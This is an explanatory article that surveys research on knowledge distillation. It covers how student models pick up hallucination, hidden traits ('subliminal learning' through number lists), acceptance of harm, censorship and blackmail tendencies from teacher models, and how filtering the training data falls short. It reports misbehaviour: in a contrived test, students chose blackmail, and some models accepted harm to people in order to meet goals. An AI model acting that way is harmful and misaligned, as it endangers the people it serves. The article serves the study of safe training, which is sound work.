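A student model can become less honest even when every answer in its training data is true. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) gives the example of a question about where the 1988 Breeders' Cup horse races took place, which was Churchill Downs. When trained on this answer, a student that knows it from pretraining practices recalling it, but a student that doesn't know it practices guessing a racetrack.

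An invented example shows how this leads to false answers. Suppose a student knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and its teacher knows those 40 and 20 more. The teacher answers 60 questions and writes "I don't know" for the other 40. The training data then contains confident answers to 20 of the 60 questions the student can't answer, so the student learns to give a definite answer a third of the time when it doesn't know. On 100 similar new questions, it would answer 40 correctly and guess at about 20, usually wrongly. If the training data had matched the student's own knowledge, with "I don't know" as the answer to all 60, the student would have had no reason to guess.

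Wee and Baghdadi tested this with two sizes of LLaMA. Each model answered trivia questions, and the researchers replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know". They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on each set of answers and tested it on about 17,500 new questions. After five passes through the data, it gave 426 wrong answers when trained on its own data and 1,134 when trained on the 13-billion-parameter model's data. Correct answers also increased, from 6,614 to 7,475, so nearly half of the additional answers were wrong. Across five lengths of training, using the larger model's data increased wrong answers by 44 to 234 percent, with an average of 125 percent.

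A few unfamiliar facts in the training data do little harm at first. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models learn such facts slowly, but that their tendency to make things up rises in proportion as they learn them.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) found the same problem in OpenAssistant's human-written answers. The researchers split each answer into separate claims, had GPT-5 mini write five questions about each claim, and checked whether the base version of Qwen3 4B could answer them consistently. About four fifths of the claims that required factual knowledge passed this check. The researchers then trained the model on versions of the answers with different shares of passing claims and had it write biographies of 500 people.

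| Share of known claims in training | Claims in the biographies that were supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All three versions contained the same number of refusals, so the extra caution in the first row came from the claims. The student was right more often partly because it declined to describe over 40 percent of the people, and it gave a smaller total amount of correct information. In another test, the same approach made a model better at refusing unanswerable questions, but the model also wrongly refused answerable ones more often.

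Having the base model write its own answers didn't help here. Only 34.0 percent of that student's biographical claims were supported, compared with 36.0 percent after training on the original OpenAssistant answers, because a base model also makes things up. The self-written data in the LLaMA experiment worked better, probably because the researchers had checked it against an answer key. Training a student on Tulu 3's much larger mix didn't help either, with 34.4 percent of its claims supported.

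### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on traits that its text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
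4. The student is fine-tuned on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats. Asked for its favorite animal, it now names the cat more often.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for some animals in Qwen2.5 7B. The effect normally requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is

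dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any prompt, even a list of numbers, therefore tends to move the student toward the teacher's weights and whatever traits come with them. With a different base model, the same numbers call for different changes, so the calculation no longer applies. It also covers only teachers that got their trait from training, whereas the cat lover got its trait from a prompt.

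*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removes the subliminal learning effect.

Nief and colleagues found the effect for more animals than the original study had, but also found it fragile. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Before training, Qwen2.5 named the wolf 8.9 percent of the time. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model, it did so 1.0 percent of the time at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22.0 percent at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also nearly disappeared at rank 32 (12.9 percent) when they tested the trained model without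 the standard opening prompt used in training. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

Their title calls subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. That may be too broad, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains the GPT models. Other studies have found related effects:

- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favorite colors with Qwen2.5 7B. Students often shifted toward the teacher's color or a similar one.
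- *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained a teacher on the questions of GPQA, a science exam. Every student's GPQA score improved, even when it trained only on the teacher's number lists. A hidden habit of refusing whenever a trigger appeared passed only weakly through text.
- *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's trait could reach a student through scores alone, although the student trained only on its own outputs. The effect wasn't detectable when the judge came from a different model.

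### Traits in ordinary answers

A different base model gives less protection when the training data consists of ordinary answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3 32B, one to accept risks of harm to people in order to meet a goal and one to avoid them. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, unrelated to safety, and the researchers kept only correct answers.

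They trained smaller assistants on these answers and tested them on workplace decisions in which meeting a goal could hurt someone. Qwen2.5 7B avoided the harmful option 58.7 percent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0 percent after learning from the other. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, from a different model family, avoided it 51.5 and 28.1 percent of the time, respectively. The effect was weaker when the teachers were made from a Mistral model, and in that case Granite showed almost none.

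Divergence tokens made up about 2 percent of the text. Excluding them cut the gap between Granite's two students from 23.5 to 9.5 points and the gap between Qwen's from 27.7 to 19.6. Rewriting the answers with another model didn't remove the effect. The students' refusals of harmful requests didn't consistently follow their teachers', so a standard refusal test could miss what the students had inherited.

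### Does censorship pass to the student?

These results suggest that an assistant trained on a censored model's answers might become censored too. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, July 2026) reported a case where this didn't happen. (This is a different Yu from the one behind CoT-Self-Instruct.) All three work for CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, so it has a commercial interest in distillation looking safe. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese models.

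The researchers trained OpenAI's open-weight assistant GPT-OSS 120B on answers about finance generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then asked it 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a question about China with a similar one about another country. One pair, for example, was about the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor. Four judge models scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Comparing the scores within each pair separates reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss grim subjects in general.

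In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy found the opposite with a different teacher, a different student and varied prompts. The table gives the results for the 76 most political pairs in the CTGT study and for 90 questions in Conmy's.

| | Yu and colleagues | Conmy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5 9B |
| Student | GPT-OSS 120B, a finished assistant | Llama 3.2 3B, a base model |
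| Training prompts | Finance | 20,000 varied prompts |
| Measure | Extra censorship on China (points) | Documented facts denied |
| Teacher's result | 45.5 | about 44% |
| Student before training | 0.4 | about 1% |
| Student after training | −1.4 | about 35% |

In Conmy's experiment, a filter removed every example that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, which was only four of the 20,000. The denials must have come from the rest of the data. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content may be responsible.

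Neither student shared its teacher's base model, so subliminal learning in the narrow sense wouldn't predict transfer in either case. Two differences between the cases could explain the results. The first is that answers about option pricing contain little about how to discuss politics or history, while 20,000 varied prompts cover much more of an assistant's behavior. The second is that GPT-OSS had already learned how to answer questions about China, and the finance training contained little that would change those answers. A base model has no settled way of answering, so it may adopt its teacher's way on every topic. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) supports the first explanation, citing evidence that traits can transfer between different models when the prompts are broad.

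Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the students differed greatly in size. The imprinting results are also a reason for caution, because they involved narrow data and finished assistants. Semafor points out that the CTGT study covers a single teacher-student pairing and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The study shows that a censored teacher doesn't always produce a censored student, but it doesn't show that training on such a teacher's output is generally safe.

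### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

If a model can pick up a trait from answers that don't mention it, deleting the answers that do mention it won't reliably prevent that. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* tested this by training the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 10,000 prompts. The trained model picked up the unwanted habits of doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

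The researchers traced the first habit mainly to prompts involving dates and the second to prompts involving role-play. Each group made up between 5 and 8 percent of the data. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the habits, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with those of other models largely removed the habits. Deletion probably had little effect because it left the student model with no examples of what to do instead, so the student generalized from the teacher's other answers.

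Conmy found the same pattern with a student of Google's Gemma 4. The student chose blackmail in about 26 percent of trials whether or not the training data included role-play, but in 8.7 percent when another model had answered the role-play prompts. In the censorship experiment, adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model cut the student's denials from about 35 to 5 percent. When the censored teacher answered the same questions, denials rose to 48 percent. The safety examples for Alpaca's students also worked by showing the model what to do. But a developer has to know which behavior to correct, and someone reading the number lists would not have guessed that training on them had made the student prefer wolves.

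A developer should therefore test a teacher's behavior as well as its accuracy, and test the student on subjects that the training data didn't cover. Choosing a teacher with a different base model reduces the risk of subliminal learning in the narrow sense, but not the risk of other kinds of transfer. For factual questions, the developer may also need to limit the best-informed teacher's answers to what the student knows. Later safety training may not make up for a bad choice of teacher. When Tang and Yen gave their students further preference training, all the students became more careful about harm, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher were still less careful than those taught by the original model.
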